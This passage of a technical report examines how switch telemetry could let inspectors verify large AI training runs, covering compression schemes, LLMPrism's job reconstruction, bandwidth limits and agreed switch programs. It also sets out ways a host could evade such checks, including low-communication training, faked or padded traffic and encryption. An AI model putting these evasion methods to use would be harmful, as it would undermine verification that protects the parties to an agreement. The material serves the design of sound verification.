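| 3 | First and third, by XOR | 1111 | 1111 XOR 0100 = 1011, so the third is leaf 11 |
| 4 | Second and third, by XOR | 0101 | 0101 XOR 1011 = 1110, so the second is spine 2 |

Each packet carried at most four bits, and four packets were enough to rebuild the path. In real networks, switch numbers are often 32 bits long. When a number does not fit, each switch writes a short hash computed from its number and the packet's identifier, and the collector rules out the switches on its list whose hashes do not match.

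In an emulated network, Ben Basat and colleagues used PINT to rebuild a path of 59 switches from an average of 42 packets, using 16 bits in each. In 99 percent of trials, 94 packets were enough. Two earlier methods with the same overhead needed at least 1,000 packets on average. PINT could also record paths, delays and congestion-control data together in 16 bits per packet. By comparison, the first six INT items add 32 bytes to a packet at every switch.

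This saves space in the packets, but the last switch still removes a digest from every packet and passes it on for analysis. Unless the digests are combined on the way, the collector receives as many reports as before, though each report is smaller.

PINT also works best when all the packets of a flow take the same path. In a Spectrum-X network they take different paths, so the collector would receive a mixture of digests. PINT can detect the inconsistency, and it can follow several paths if each packet carries extra bits to distinguish them. But no single packet has a complete record, a weakness that *Dynamic SLA-aware Network Slice Monitoring* (2025) also points out in methods of this kind.

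### DeltaINT: only what has changed

Successive packets of a flow often encounter almost the same conditions. *DeltaINT* (Sheng, Huang and Lee, 2021) uses this to leave out repeated values. Each switch stores the last value it wrote into a packet of a given flow and writes a new one only if it differs from the stored value by more than a threshold. A few extra bits in the packet show which values are present.

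Suppose a switch measures 10, 11 and 10 for three packets and the threshold is 1. It writes 10 into the first packet and nothing into the other two. If the value then rises slowly to 12, the switch writes again, because it compares each measurement with the last value it wrote rather than with the previous packet's measurement.

In a simulation of fault detection, DeltaINT cut average telemetry per packet by 93 percent, from 112 bits to 8.1. It used about one bit per packet to trace paths, compared with eight for PINT, and 2.4 bits to measure delays in one test workload, compared with 9.9 for PINT. It also traced a path from a single packet, because the first packet of each flow carries all the switch numbers.

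The switch needs memory to store the last values for every flow. If two flows need the same place in memory, the switch may drop one of them from memory and write its values again. This wastes some space but loses no data. On a Tofino, DeltaINT took up at most 304 kilobytes and half of the 12 stages.

The 93 percent saving is for steady conditions. *LINT* (Chowdhury, Boutaba and François, 2021) tested a related idea on records of real traffic. Each switch predicts the estimate the collector will use if it receives no new value, and writes a new value only if that estimate would be too inaccurate. This saved about 25 percent while finding more than 90 percent of the congested flows and switches that full INT found.

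A missing value is ambiguous to an inspector, because the measurement may have stayed the same or the host may have raised the threshold. *Dynamic SLA-aware Network Slice Monitoring* proposes letting the control plane adjust thresholds while the network is running, separately for each measurement and group of users. That would help an operator but give an inspector more settings to check.

### Reporting only events

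Event reporting goes further by ignoring traffic that is moving normally. *Flow Event Telemetry on Programmable Data Plane* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes Alibaba's NetSeer, which detects four kinds of event: dropped packets, long queues, path changes and pauses. The switch merges reports of the same event affecting packets in the same flow, compresses them and sends them in batches.

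Alibaba wanted this because its engineers spent most of their time looking for the causes of faults. In one case, it took about two days to establish that a disk, not the network, was occasionally slowing a customer's storage requests. NetSeer shortened the search for causes by 61 to 99 percent in the cases that Zhou and colleagues studied. Its reports added 0.01 percent to the traffic, compared with 31 percent for an earlier system that reported on packets generally. On a fully loaded 51.2-terabit switch, 0.01 percent would be about 5 gigabits per second, or 55 terabytes per day.

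This works very well for finding faults. But as with INT's own event reports, a healthy training run might trigger few reports while moving petabytes of data that an inspector would want to count.

### Totals for each pair of machines

An inspector who wants to account for a cluster's traffic mainly needs to know which machines exchanged data, how much and roughly when, and could do without most of what INT records. A switch can add up the bytes itself, as the monitoring program described earlier does, and report the totals at fixed intervals.

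*In-band Network Telemetry (INT)*, a guide to the software platform SD-Fabric, says that each switch normally sends one report per second for each flow it watches, and more if something changes. These reports describe individual packets rather than byte totals, but they show that engineers already consider one report per second reasonable. The guide also warns that the reports travel over the same network as the traffic, so a fault can destroy both a packet and the report about it. If reports carried cumulative totals, the next one to arrive would still include the traffic counted in a lost report.

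The volume depends on how many destinations each GPU has, which is only one in a ring exchange. Suppose the different kinds of exchange in a training run give each GPU 16 destinations in a given second, and only the sender's leaf switch counts the traffic. The cluster of 4,096 GPUs then has 65,536 totals to report each second. At 100 bytes each, that is 6.6 megabytes per second, or 566 gigabytes per day, about 760,000 times less than reporting every packet would produce. Six months of records would take up about 100 terabytes.

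Even if every GPU sent data to all 4,095 others every second, the cluster would produce 1.7 gigabytes per second, or 145 terabytes per day. That is a lot to store for months, and a few collectors like AmLight's could probably receive it only if the reports arrived in batches, because there would be almost 17 million totals each second.

| What one fully loaded leaf switch reports | Data per day | What the inspector loses |
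|---|---|---|
| Every packet | 13.5 petabytes | Nothing that the reports include |
| Events only, at NetSeer's rate | 55 terabytes | All normal traffic |
| One packet in 1,000 | 13.5 terabytes | Most small flows and exact totals |
| Totals each second, all 4,095 destinations per GPU | 2.3 terabytes | Paths, delays and timing within each second |
| Totals each second, 16 destinations per GPU | 8.8 gigabytes | Paths, delays and timing within each second |

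One-second totals would not show how traffic varies during a gradient exchange that lasts a quarter of a second. Totals reported every tenth of a second would show more of this variation and would still produce only 5.7 terabytes per day for the whole cluster, with 16 destinations per GPU. If the inspector also wanted paths, the switches could report each path only when it changed, as in AmLight's database, although this would save little in a network that routes every packet separately.

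Switches can run short of memory in networks with very many flows. *Compact Data Structures for Network Telemetry* (2023) surveys ways to fit measurements into a switch's small register arrays, often by accepting approximate results. *Rethinking Telemetry Design for Fine-Grained Anomaly Detection in 5G User Planes* (2025) describes a design that keeps fixed-size summaries in the switch, because reporting every packet would be unworkable for a large telephone network. But approximation isn't always necessary. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) designed *OmniMon* to measure every flow in a large data center without error.

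A training cluster is an easier case. A leaf switch with 64 GPUs that each send to 16 destinations needs 1,024 counters, or 8 kilobytes at eight bytes each. Counters for all 4,095 destinations would need 2.1 megabytes, plus space for the table that identifies each pair. The program should also have one counter for traffic that matches no entry in that table. The sum of all the counters should agree with the ordinary byte counter on each port, after allowing for packet headers. A large difference would mean the table had missed some traffic.

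Data volume is therefore manageable if the inspector asks for totals. Getting those totals from existing equipment is harder, because port counters alone are not enough. The host would have to turn on flow counters where its switch chips have them, or install programmable switches or network cards that can do the counting.

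## What could these records reveal about AI training?

Suppose an inspector has complete and accurate traffic totals for every pair of machines in a cluster, with times and perhaps paths. The meaning of these totals depends on how the host divides training among its GPUs, because each way of dividing it produces different traffic.

### Four ways to divide the work

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this traffic for a small model of 128 million parameters, similar to OpenAI's early GPT-2. A training step ends with one update of the parameters.

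In data parallelism, copies of the model, called replicas, combine their gradients at the end of the step. For the small model, the gradients are 256 megabytes, two bytes for each parameter. Their size depends on the model's size and not on how much text the replicas have processed, so a host can have each replica process several batches of text before they combine gradients without adding gradient traffic.

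Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages and assigns each stage to a different GPU. Each stage sends its intermediate results, or activations, to the next, and corrections of the same size travel back later in the step. Each transfer's size in bytes is the number of tokens times the model's width (how many values represent each token) times the bytes per value. At two bytes per value, a batch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens in a model 768 values wide produces about 50 megabytes in each direction.

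Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer. The GPUs must combine those 50 megabytes of activations four times per layer, or 48 times per batch in a model with 12 layers. In Avesani and colleagues' example, this happens every 1.5 milliseconds during the first half of the step, so this traffic normally stays on the hosts' scale-up links.

Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many blocks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Different GPUs hold different experts and send each token's activations to the GPUs that hold its experts, so every GPU in the group may communicate with every other.

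| Method | What the GPUs exchange | How often | Does it cross the switches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | Usually |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations, between neighboring stages | For each batch | Usually |
| Tensor parallelism | Activations, within each layer | Several times per layer | Rarely |
| Expert parallelism | Activations of selected tokens | In every layer with experts | When the group outgrows its scale-up unit |

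Large training runs combine these methods, and most of the resulting traffic never reaches a leaf switch. For one training step of Llama 3 70B on 128 GPUs, *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) lists 35.8 terabytes of tensor-parallel traffic, 840 gigabytes of data-parallel traffic and 48 gigabytes of pipeline traffic. Only the data-parallel and pipeline traffic crosses the data center network, so its switches would handle about 2.4 percent of the total.

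Mixture-of-experts models put more traffic on the switches. In *Switching Efficiency*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,096 GPUs in servers of eight. Counting the switches inside servers, data passed through about one switch on average in training ordinary models and about 2.4 in training mixture-of-experts models. The difference arises mainly when a group of experts occupies more than eight GPUs and so spans more than one server. In a 72-GPU rack, much larger groups could stay on scale-up links, so an inspector could see quite different traffic from the same model in older and newer clusters.

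### LLMPrism: reconstructing jobs from flow records

The best evidence that network records can reveal the structure of training comes from a cloud provider. Customers who rent GPUs often keep their training setup secret, which makes it hard for the provider to tell why a job is slow. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong developed to diagnose customers' jobs from outside. Huawei has run the system on a production platform since October 2024.

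LLMPrism starts with flow records, which normally give each flow's start time, source, destination, size and duration, and the switches it crossed. The system does not need access to the customer's software or packet contents.

LLMPrism first groups GPUs into jobs. It starts with each GPU in its own group and merges two groups whenever it finds a flow between them. This alone would split many jobs into several groups. If a job uses tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs of each server, each GPU may exchange gradients only with the GPUs in the same position in other servers, which would produce eight groups for one job. LLMPrism therefore uses a map of the cluster to merge groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

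Next, LLMPrism divides the traffic into training steps. Flows within a step follow one another closely, and a longer gap separates one step from the next. For each pair of GPUs, LLMPrism estimates the probability that the pattern of gaps has changed, and marks a new step when that probability exceeds 95 percent.

LLMPrism can then distinguish data parallelism from pipeline parallelism. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs are all the same size because each carries the activations for a batch of the same size. The gradient exchange in data parallelism is much larger, and the software usually splits it into flows of several sizes. LLMPrism counts the different flow sizes between a pair of GPUs in each step, then labels the pair "pipeline" if the most common count across steps is one, and "data" otherwise.

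Lost packets and incomplete records can cause LLMPrism to mislabel traffic, so it checks the labels against each other. If GPU A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, then all three hold the same part of the model in different replicas. Any traffic between A and C must also be data-parallel, even if the first test labeled it "pipeline".

Finally, LLMPrism builds a timeline for each GPU. A step ends when its gradient exchange ends, and the system treats the gaps between transfers as computation.

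Jiang and colleagues tested these stages separately:

| Task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group GPUs into jobs | One minute of flows from a 2,880-GPU cluster | 19 jobs, which the customers helped to confirm |
| Separate data from pipeline parallelism | Five jobs of 1,024 GPUs, one minute of flows | 100% of GPU pairs correct, or 96% without the correction rule |
| Reconstruct the timeline | One job of 1,024 GPUs, compared with software logs | Error within 0.3% |

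These results are strong and cover several models and training methods. But the records came from packets that the switches mirrored to a storage server, not from INT. The test customers were also internal users who were not hiding anything. A host could confuse the system by sending a little traffic between two unrelated jobs, which the first stage would then merge.

The tests also do not show whether LLMPrism could distinguish training from other work. It treats the jobs it finds as training jobs, and the 100 percent accuracy is only for separating two kinds of traffic within them.

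INT-XD reports on every packet could supply the same information, since they include times, switches and packet headers, but their volume would be enormous. Traffic totals for each pair of machines would produce much less data and still be enough to group GPUs into jobs, which requires only a list of which GPUs communicate. Totals for each second could also show training steps that last several seconds, but they would combine flows of different sizes, so LLMPrism's test for pipeline traffic would no longer work.

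### Working backward from a gradient exchange

Byte totals can also indicate the size of the model. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, gradients of two bytes each and 64 replicas. One set of gradients takes up 140 gigabytes. In the ring method, each of *n* replicas sends 2 × (*n* − 1) / *n* times that amount, so the traffic from each replica in each step is

2 × 63/64 × 140 GB ≈ 276 GB

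The same formula gives Zabreyko and colleagues' figure of 840 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B, with four replicas each sending 2 × 3/4 × 140 gigabytes. In their setup, a replica occupies 32 GPUs. With 64 such replicas, the example has 2,048 GPUs, each sending about 8.6 gigabytes per step. This takes 0.17 seconds through a 400-gigabit-per-second port.

An inspector would run the calculation backward. The flow records show that each GPU belongs to a group of 64 that exchange gradients, so there are 64 replicas. Adding up what the 32 GPUs of one replica send gives 276 gigabytes per step, and dividing by 2 × 63/64 gives 140 gigabytes of gradients. Several models would fit this result:

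| Assumption about the training software | Parameters that fit 276 GB |
|---|---|
| One byte per gradient value | 140 billion |
| Two bytes per value | 70 billion |
| Four bytes per value | 35 billion |
| Two bytes per value, with parameters divided among the replicas | About 47 billion |

The last row refers to a common memory-saving method in which each replica stores only part of the parameters and collects the rest when it needs them. According to Avesani and colleagues, this produces about 1.5 times the traffic of ordinary data parallelism.

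The ambiguity matters less if the inspector is checking a declaration. Suppose the host declared that it is adapting a 7-billion-parameter model with two-byte gradients on the same 64 replicas. Each replica should then send about 28 gigabytes per step. If the inspector measured 55 gigabytes, four-byte values would explain it, but the host would need some other explanation for 276 gigabytes.

The number of tokens in each step is harder to determine because the size of the gradients does not depend on it, but pipeline traffic helps. If the model is 8,192 values wide and each value takes two bytes, every token adds 16,384 bytes in each direction between two stages. A replica that sends 2.1 gigabytes forward across one such boundary has processed about 131,000 tokens, or 8.4 million across all 64 replicas. But if the model were half as wide, the same traffic would mean twice as many tokens. If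 a host fits each replica into one scale-up unit, there may be no pipeline traffic on the switches.

Total computation depends on both uncertain quantities. At about six operations per parameter per token, the example uses 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per step. The earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 405B implies about 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, and at that rate a step takes 4.3 seconds. A 60-day run would take about 1.2 million steps and use 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An inspector who knew only how long each step took could not be sure that the GPUs were working the whole time.

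The number of GPUs times their peak speed times the duration of the run gives an upper limit on the run's operations, here about 10<sup>25</sup>. The inspector can calculate this limit without network records, by counting chips. The records add evidence that the 2,048 GPUs worked together on one model, which would be important under an agreement that limits the size of single training runs.

Measurements suggest that the backward calculation works well for gradients and badly for some other traffic. Borzyk (2026), in *Understanding LLM Communication*, trained small models on four GPUs and compared the traffic with standard formulas:

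| Method | Predicted, GB per GPU | Measured, GB per GPU | Measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Pipeline parallelism, average | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Tensor parallelism | 8.05 | 22.15 | 2.75 |
| Expert parallelism | 3.15 | 13.03 | 4.1 |

The average for pipeline parallelism hides large errors for individual GPUs. The formula predicted more traffic for the two middle stages, but Borzyk measured more for the first and last. For tensor parallelism, the training software combined activations far more often than the formula assumes. An inspector who worked backward from expert traffic could overestimate the work about fourfold. Borzyk's data came from the logs of NVIDIA's communication software, where each operation is recorded by name, so they are more detailed than anything a switch could record.

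### What paths, delays and queues add

Paths show where a job is located, which matters because a ring exchange can look smaller than it is from the middle of the network. Zabreyko and colleagues point out that a ring needs only one flow into each rack and one out, however many of the rack's GPUs take part. An inspector with records from spine switches alone would know which racks belonged to the ring but might miss most of its GPUs. Records from leaf switches would also include traffic between servers in the same rack, if it crossed a leaf.

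Hop latency and queue depth mainly help explain changes in speed. In one case that Jiang and colleagues describe, gradient traffic through most switches averaged between 100 and 180 gigabits per second over an hour, while traffic through a few averaged only 30 to 60. Such a slowdown lengthens training steps, and an inspector without delay data might think the host had changed the model or the batch size when the cause was congestion. Congestion is common in shared clusters. Zabreyko and colleagues cite a report from Alibaba that it slowed up to 36.1 percent of training jobs.

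Even so, flow durations would reveal most of this, since congestion lengthens the gradient exchange and extra computation lengthens the gap between exchanges. Queue measurements would confirm the explanation but reveal little about what the GPUs are computing. An inspector who has to choose would do better with complete byte totals at short intervals than with detailed delay records for a sample of packets.

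### Training, inference and the cases between them

Large-scale training produces far more network traffic than simple inference. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) ran both on two servers with two GPUs each. Training averaged two to three gigabytes per second between the servers. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes.

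Their models were small enough to run on a single server, so the traffic between servers was little more than requests and answers. Large services often spread one model over many servers. Si and colleagues note that exchanges between experts during inference carry a few megabytes per operation, and a busy service may repeat them in layer after layer. If the expert groups extend beyond a scale-up unit, the switches could carry heavy traffic even when no training is taking place. The inspector would then have to look for the pattern of training traffic, in which replicas combine gradients at regular intervals. Running copies of a finished model does not require this.

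Other kinds of work fall between these two:

- Full fine-tuning continues to train all the parameters of an existing model, so each step produces the same traffic as in the original training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's "training" test was in fact a fine-tuning run of 400 steps. An inspector could recognize fine-tuning only by its shorter duration, and a host could stop a long run and restart it under another name.
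- LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of additional parameters. If these amount to 1 percent of the 70-billion-parameter model, each replica sends 2.8 gigabytes per step, which resembles the traffic of a much smaller model.
- Reinforcement learning has the model generate many answers and then trains it on the ones that score well. Most of the computation may be inference. The trained parameters have to get back to the machines that generate the answers, which might produce regular one-way transfers, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this and list reinforcement learning as a weakness of their method.
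- Scientific computing can also use thousands of GPUs that exchange data at regular intervals. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention weather simulation as a workload they left out. It might cause false alarms.

None of these experiments shows that an inspector could reliably classify mixed work in a large cluster from switch records. Other measurements provide better evidence for classification. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the electrical signals of GPUs with a probe. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, including for models that were not in their classifier's training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses hardware telemetry from 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised,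 along with 40 inference and 19 other workloads.

Power measurements would complement network records, because a power signal can show that a GPU is training and flow records can show which other GPUs are training with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to distinguish as they converge, which may make both approaches less reliable.

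### What metadata leaves out

Two training runs with the same architecture and settings would produce nearly the same network traffic even if one used novels and the other used virus genomes. Verifying an agreement that restricts what a model may learn would therefore require other evidence.

Records from the scale-out network also omit the traffic inside scale-up units, which was more than 97 percent of the total in the Llama example. Avesani and colleagues explain that engineers can capture and analyze RoCEv2 packets with standard tools, while NVIDIA's NVLink is proprietary and hard to inspect without special hardware. Training a model entirely within one 72-GPU rack might produce almost no traffic on the leaf switches except data loading and checkpoints.

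Traffic also does not prove that any arithmetic took place. In *Reconstructing LLM Training Workloads*, Vogt, Yang and colleagues (2025) programmed a Tofino switch to imitate training traffic so that engineers could test networks without expensive GPUs. In one pattern, the switch sent 100 gigabits per second for two seconds out of every nine. The prototype reproduced only the timing and intensity of the bursts, but a similar device could make idle GPUs appear busy. A host might want to fake training traffic if it had declared a long training run as cover for other work on the same chips.

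Encryption mostly hides information that the metadata doesn't include anyway. If the servers encrypt only the payload, the switches can still record addresses, packet sizes and times. LLMPrism's method uses only these, so it should still work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin likewise note that a host could encrypt everything that passes through a bandwidth limiter.

Encryption at a lower level hides more from the switches. With IPsec, a common standard for encrypting internet packets, the servers can also encrypt the UDP and RoCE headers. A switch can then still match packets by their IP addresses, but a watchlist entry that selects RoCEv2 by its port number no longer works. If the servers send their packets through a shared encrypted tunnel, the switches between its two ends record only the addresses of those ends, so the records no longer distinguish individual GPUs. MACsec instead encrypts each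 link separately. Every switch decrypts the packets before forwarding them, so its telemetry is unaffected, but a network tap on the cable could reveal little more than how much data passed and when.

Encryption alone does not hide the volume or timing of traffic. To hide the bursts in the 70-billion-parameter example, a host could fill the gaps with meaningless packets, but it would have to send about 25 times as much data in total. It could instead spread each gradient exchange over the whole step, which would flatten the bursts into a steady two gigabytes per second from each GPU and leave the byte totals unchanged.

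### Training that needs less communication

The amount of gradient traffic depends on the training method. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023, each replica trains alone for many steps, often several hundred, before combining its changes with those of the others. If the 64 replicas in the example synchronized every 500 steps, each would send 276 gigabytes every 36 minutes instead of every 4.3 seconds.

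Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this as a way to evade detection. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic between their two servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. There was no traffic for most of the run, apart from occasional bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. They still detected the training easily because inference used only about 10 kilobytes per second. The bursts might be much harder to find in a cluster that also carried storage traffic and exchanges between a model's experts.

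Low-communication training would also mislead a system that groups GPUs by their recent traffic. In most one-minute windows, the 64 replicas would not communicate, so LLMPrism's method would report 64 jobs of 32 GPUs instead of one job of 2,048. An inspector would need records covering several hours to find that the replicas were connected. If an agreement limited the number of GPUs in one job, a short window could make a violation look like 64 permitted jobs.

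These methods somewhat reduce the quality of the trained model, at least at larger scales. Scher and Thiergart review experiments in which DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps, matched ordinary training for a model of 150 million parameters. At 1.1 billion parameters, DiLoCo did slightly worse than ordinary training when it exchanged updates every 125 steps, and worse still at every 500. The host can also compress what it sends. One method shrank gradients by a factor of 117 without harming the results of fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart guess that less frequent exchanges and compression could together reduce communication 10,000-fold.

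Larger runs have since used such techniques. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* cites INTELLECT-1, a training run across distant sites that reportedly cut data-parallel traffic by a factor of about 400. The paper puts the largest public DiLoCo-type runs at around 10 billion parameters, far below the largest models. But a government with a strong reason to train in secret might accept a less efficient run, and might have better methods than those published.

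### Checking a bandwidth limit

An agreement could use the arrangement that Scher and Thiergart suggest, with GPUs in separate groups, or pods, and only a slow connection out of each. The inspector would then check whether any pod exceeded its limit, which is much simpler than trying to recognize training in unrestricted traffic.

Scher and Thiergart calculate an illustrative limit for pods of 128 GPUs. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B requires each pod to send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second. For inference, a pod needs to receive no more than about 85 kilobytes of text per second, about 1.5 million times less. Training with 10,000 times less communication would still need 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, which would slow this reduced-communication training about 100-fold.

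Later proposals allow more traffic:

| Proposal | GPUs behind each limit | Limit, megabits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 1 | Calculation for text inference |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 8 | Tests with text, images and video |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 1,000 | Calculation that includes image-heavy services |

Ordinary port counters would be enough to check any of these limits. Lucid Computing's limit applies to the average over a minute, so a pod may send up to 7.5 gigabytes per minute. An inspector could subtract one reading of the byte counter from the next and compare the difference with this figure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor ran on the servers and took a sample every 15 seconds, and they warn that a host could time its traffic to fall between samples. A cumulative counter on the switch avoids that problem.

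Exceptions to the bandwidth limit are harder to manage. At one megabit per second, loading the full Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the host would occasionally need a faster connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing this once every 48 hours. Telemetry could help the inspector check how the host uses the faster connection, because loading a model sends data almost entirely into the pod, while a gradient exchange sends similar amounts in both directions.

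Lucid Computing adds two obstacles to its limit. Each pod has only enough memory to serve the largest permitted model, and a router assigns incoming requests to pods at random. In its example, a host secretly trains a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed size of the largest current models. The parameters and the other values that training has to store would fill the GPU memory of at least 36 pods, so the host would have to arrange the pods as a pipeline. Every token would cross the 35 boundaries between pods twice, carrying 32 kilobytes each time, or about 2.3 megabytes in all. At one gigabit per second, a pod could handle about 54 tokens per second instead of 12,000, which would make training about 220 times slower.

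Random routing increases the delay, because only about one pod in 36 holds the stage that needs a particular set of activations. Lucid Computing estimates a combined slowdown of at least 350-fold, even if the host compresses its activations and uses extra memory. The slowdown would fall to about 140-fold if the host also succeeded with two unproven techniques, stronger compression and an unusually narrow model. A host that could place all the pods with the same stage behind one router might reduce it to about 25-fold, so Lucid Computing wants the inspector to assign pods to routers and change the assignments regularly. The company produced these estimates with an AI research tool and had not yet built or tested the design.

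The proposal is much weaker against models that fit into a single pod. Lucid Computing leaves these out of its estimates, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside a pod, but argues that the limit would still prevent such training from spreading efficiently across pods. Low-communication methods cast doubt on this. If each 32-GPU replica of the 70-billion-parameter model had its own one-gigabit connection, sending 276 gigabytes would take about 37 minutes, which would slow ordinary training about 500-fold. But a replica that synchronizes every 500 steps computes for 36 minutes between exchanges and could send the data during that time with almost no delay. Faster chips would finish the 500 steps sooner and have to wait for the transfer, though compression could shorten the wait.

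Under Scher and Thiergart's limit of one megabit per second, the same exchange would take more than 25 days. That limit would also rule out the image-heavy services that Lucid Computing's limit allows, so the parties would have to decide which kinds of inference the host may offer before choosing a limit that prevents this kind of training.

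## How could an inspector's program run on the host's switches?

Port counters do not provide traffic totals for pairs or groups of machines, so the inspector needs another source for them. The host's vendor may already offer a suitable feature. Otherwise, the parties can load an agreed program onto the host's switches, the vendor can build a monitoring function into the chip, or the inspector can install its own switches.

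### Four arrangements

Vendor telemetry is the easiest to arrange, because the host runs features that its switches already have and hands over the output. The inspector could also query the counters directly instead of accepting files. The *P4Runtime Specification* (2021) describes a client that can only read statistics counters. But it generally lets any connected client read every table and the loaded program, so the host would need a filter to keep its forwarding tables private. The counter readings would also come from software on the host's own processor.

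The inspector and the host could agree on a monitoring program that counts exactly what the inspector needs. They would combine it with the host's forwarding program on one chip. This requires programmable switches, which few large clusters have.

Cankaya's research note on network taps proposes a "tapswitch" for the links inside a rack. The vendor would change the switch ASIC, for example NVIDIA's NVSwitch, so that it copies a sample of the traffic to a separate monitoring port. Most of these links are copper, which cannot be split passively as optical fiber can. But the data are already in digital form inside the switch, so a tapswitch could reach the traffic within scale-up units. Cankaya expects the extra circuits to take up very little of the chip and to add no delay.

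The obstacle is that only the vendor can modify its chip. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing, and existing racks would then need new switches. The copied traffic would also include payloads, so another device would have to reduce it to hashes or totals before anything reached the inspector. Both sides would have to trust the chip, too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that concluded that no single checking technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary.

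An inspector that supplies its own switches can place them in the middle of chosen links, but covering every link is expensive. In the example cluster of 4,096 GPUs, each link between a server and a leaf switch would take up two ports on an inspector's switch. A 12.8-terabit switch with 32 ports could cover 16 links, so the inspector would need 256 switches, compared with the host's 96. It would also need 8,192 more optical transceivers, which convert between electrical signals and light. Cankaya assumes a price of $450 each, which comes to $3.7 million. That is about 1.9 percent of the cluster's price, based on Cankaya's estimate of $12 million for 256 GPUs and their share of the facility. In a separate overview, Cankaya suggests that a whole verification system should cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

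The arrangement is much cheaper under an agreement that puts GPUs in pods with slow outside connections. If each pod had 128 GPUs and one outside connection, the same cluster would have 32 links to check, and two switches would be enough.

| Arrangement | Access the inspector needs | Main cost | Disruption | Who must trust what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor telemetry | Output files, or permission to read counters | Collectors and storage | Very little | The inspector trusts the host's switches and settings |
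| Agreed program | A say in every program the switch loads | Review, and programmable switches if the host has none | An interruption at each reload | The inspector trusts the host's switch, and the host trusts the reviewed code |
| Tapswitch | A monitoring port on each switch | Chip redesign and new switches | Replacement of installed hardware | Both sides trust the chip's vendor |
| Inspector's own switches | Physical access to chosen links | Up to hundreds of switches and thousands of transceivers | Extra delay and new points of failure | The host trusts the inspector's switches to carry its traffic |

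Cankaya also argues that deployment should take weeks or months rather than years, which makes the tapswitch less suitable for an early agreement. Such an agreement would more realistically start with vendor telemetry and add the inspector's own switches at the few links where a bandwidth limit applies. The agreed program could provide better evidence than vendor telemetry without new devices on every link, but it requires the most cooperation.

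### The life of an agreed program

Suppose the host has programmable switches and accepts the byte counter described earlier. The parties begin by jointly specifying what the program counts, on which ports, how often it reports, and what happens if a report is missing or wrong. Cankaya recommends testing the system first to learn what ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends with a finding of either error or cheating. After a missing report, for example, the host might first hand over the switch's log and then let the inspector examine the switch.

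Both sides then review the source code. The inspector looks for traffic that the program would miss, and the host looks for leaks. Automatic checkers can help the host. *P4BID* (2022) and *Securing P4 Programs by Information Flow Control* (2025) describe tools that label some data as secret and try to prove that the secret data cannot affect anything an outsider can observe. In the 2025 paper's example, a switch must not reveal congestion inside a network to anyone outside it. The paper reports tests of its tool on a set of small programs and five use cases.

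Such tools are hard to apply to a monitoring program. P4BID's proof covers one packet at a time, and the paper warns that values stored between packets could reveal secrets to someone who observes a series of packets. A byte counter consists mostly of stored values. The host also intends to reveal its traffic totals, which a strict rule against any influence would reject. Reviewers would have to define the totals as an exception and check that the program reveals nothing else.

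Next, each side compiles the source separately. The resulting binary is hard for people to read, so the parties compare their files and continue only if they are identical. This should be practical for Tofino, since Intel has published the compiler. *Isolation Mechanisms for High-Speed Packet-Processing Pipelines* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports compile times of about ten seconds for small Tofino programs. For a chip with a secret compiler, both sides would depend on the vendor.

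Both sides sign the compiled file together with its table entries, because a changed entry can stop an unchanged program from reporting. The host then loads the file. P4Runtime has one operation for installing a program and another for reading it back, and the draft *P4Runtime Specification* (2026) keeps both. The host's software responds to the read request, so reading the program back does not prove that the switch is running it.

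Locking the program in place is harder. P4Runtime can divide a switch's tables among several roles, and only one client at a time can write to the tables in each role. The inspector could control the monitoring tables while the host controlled the forwarding tables. However, the specification leaves the role definitions to users. If several clients compete for one role, the one with the highest election number gets it, and software outside P4Runtime assigns those numbers.

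One party must also have the right to replace the entire program. With that right, the host could remove the monitoring, or the inspector could shut down the host's network. The parties could avoid this choice with a switch that accepts only programs signed by both sides. The vendor would have to add the signature check, because P4Runtime provides for authenticating the clients that connect but not the programs they load.

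Once the program is running, software on the control plane reads the totals, signs them and sends them on a fixed schedule. Each update to the program must go through the same review, compilation, signing and loading. A full restart erases the switch's forwarding state, so the control plane should send a last set of totals beforehand and record the restart. Otherwise the inspector could not tell how much traffic had passed since the previous report.

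When the agreement ends, the host loads a program without the counter, and both sides cancel the signing keys. If the host retires a switch earlier, the inspector should witness its removal, because a switch that disappears from the records could still be carrying traffic elsewhere in the building.

### Why it is hard to combine two programs

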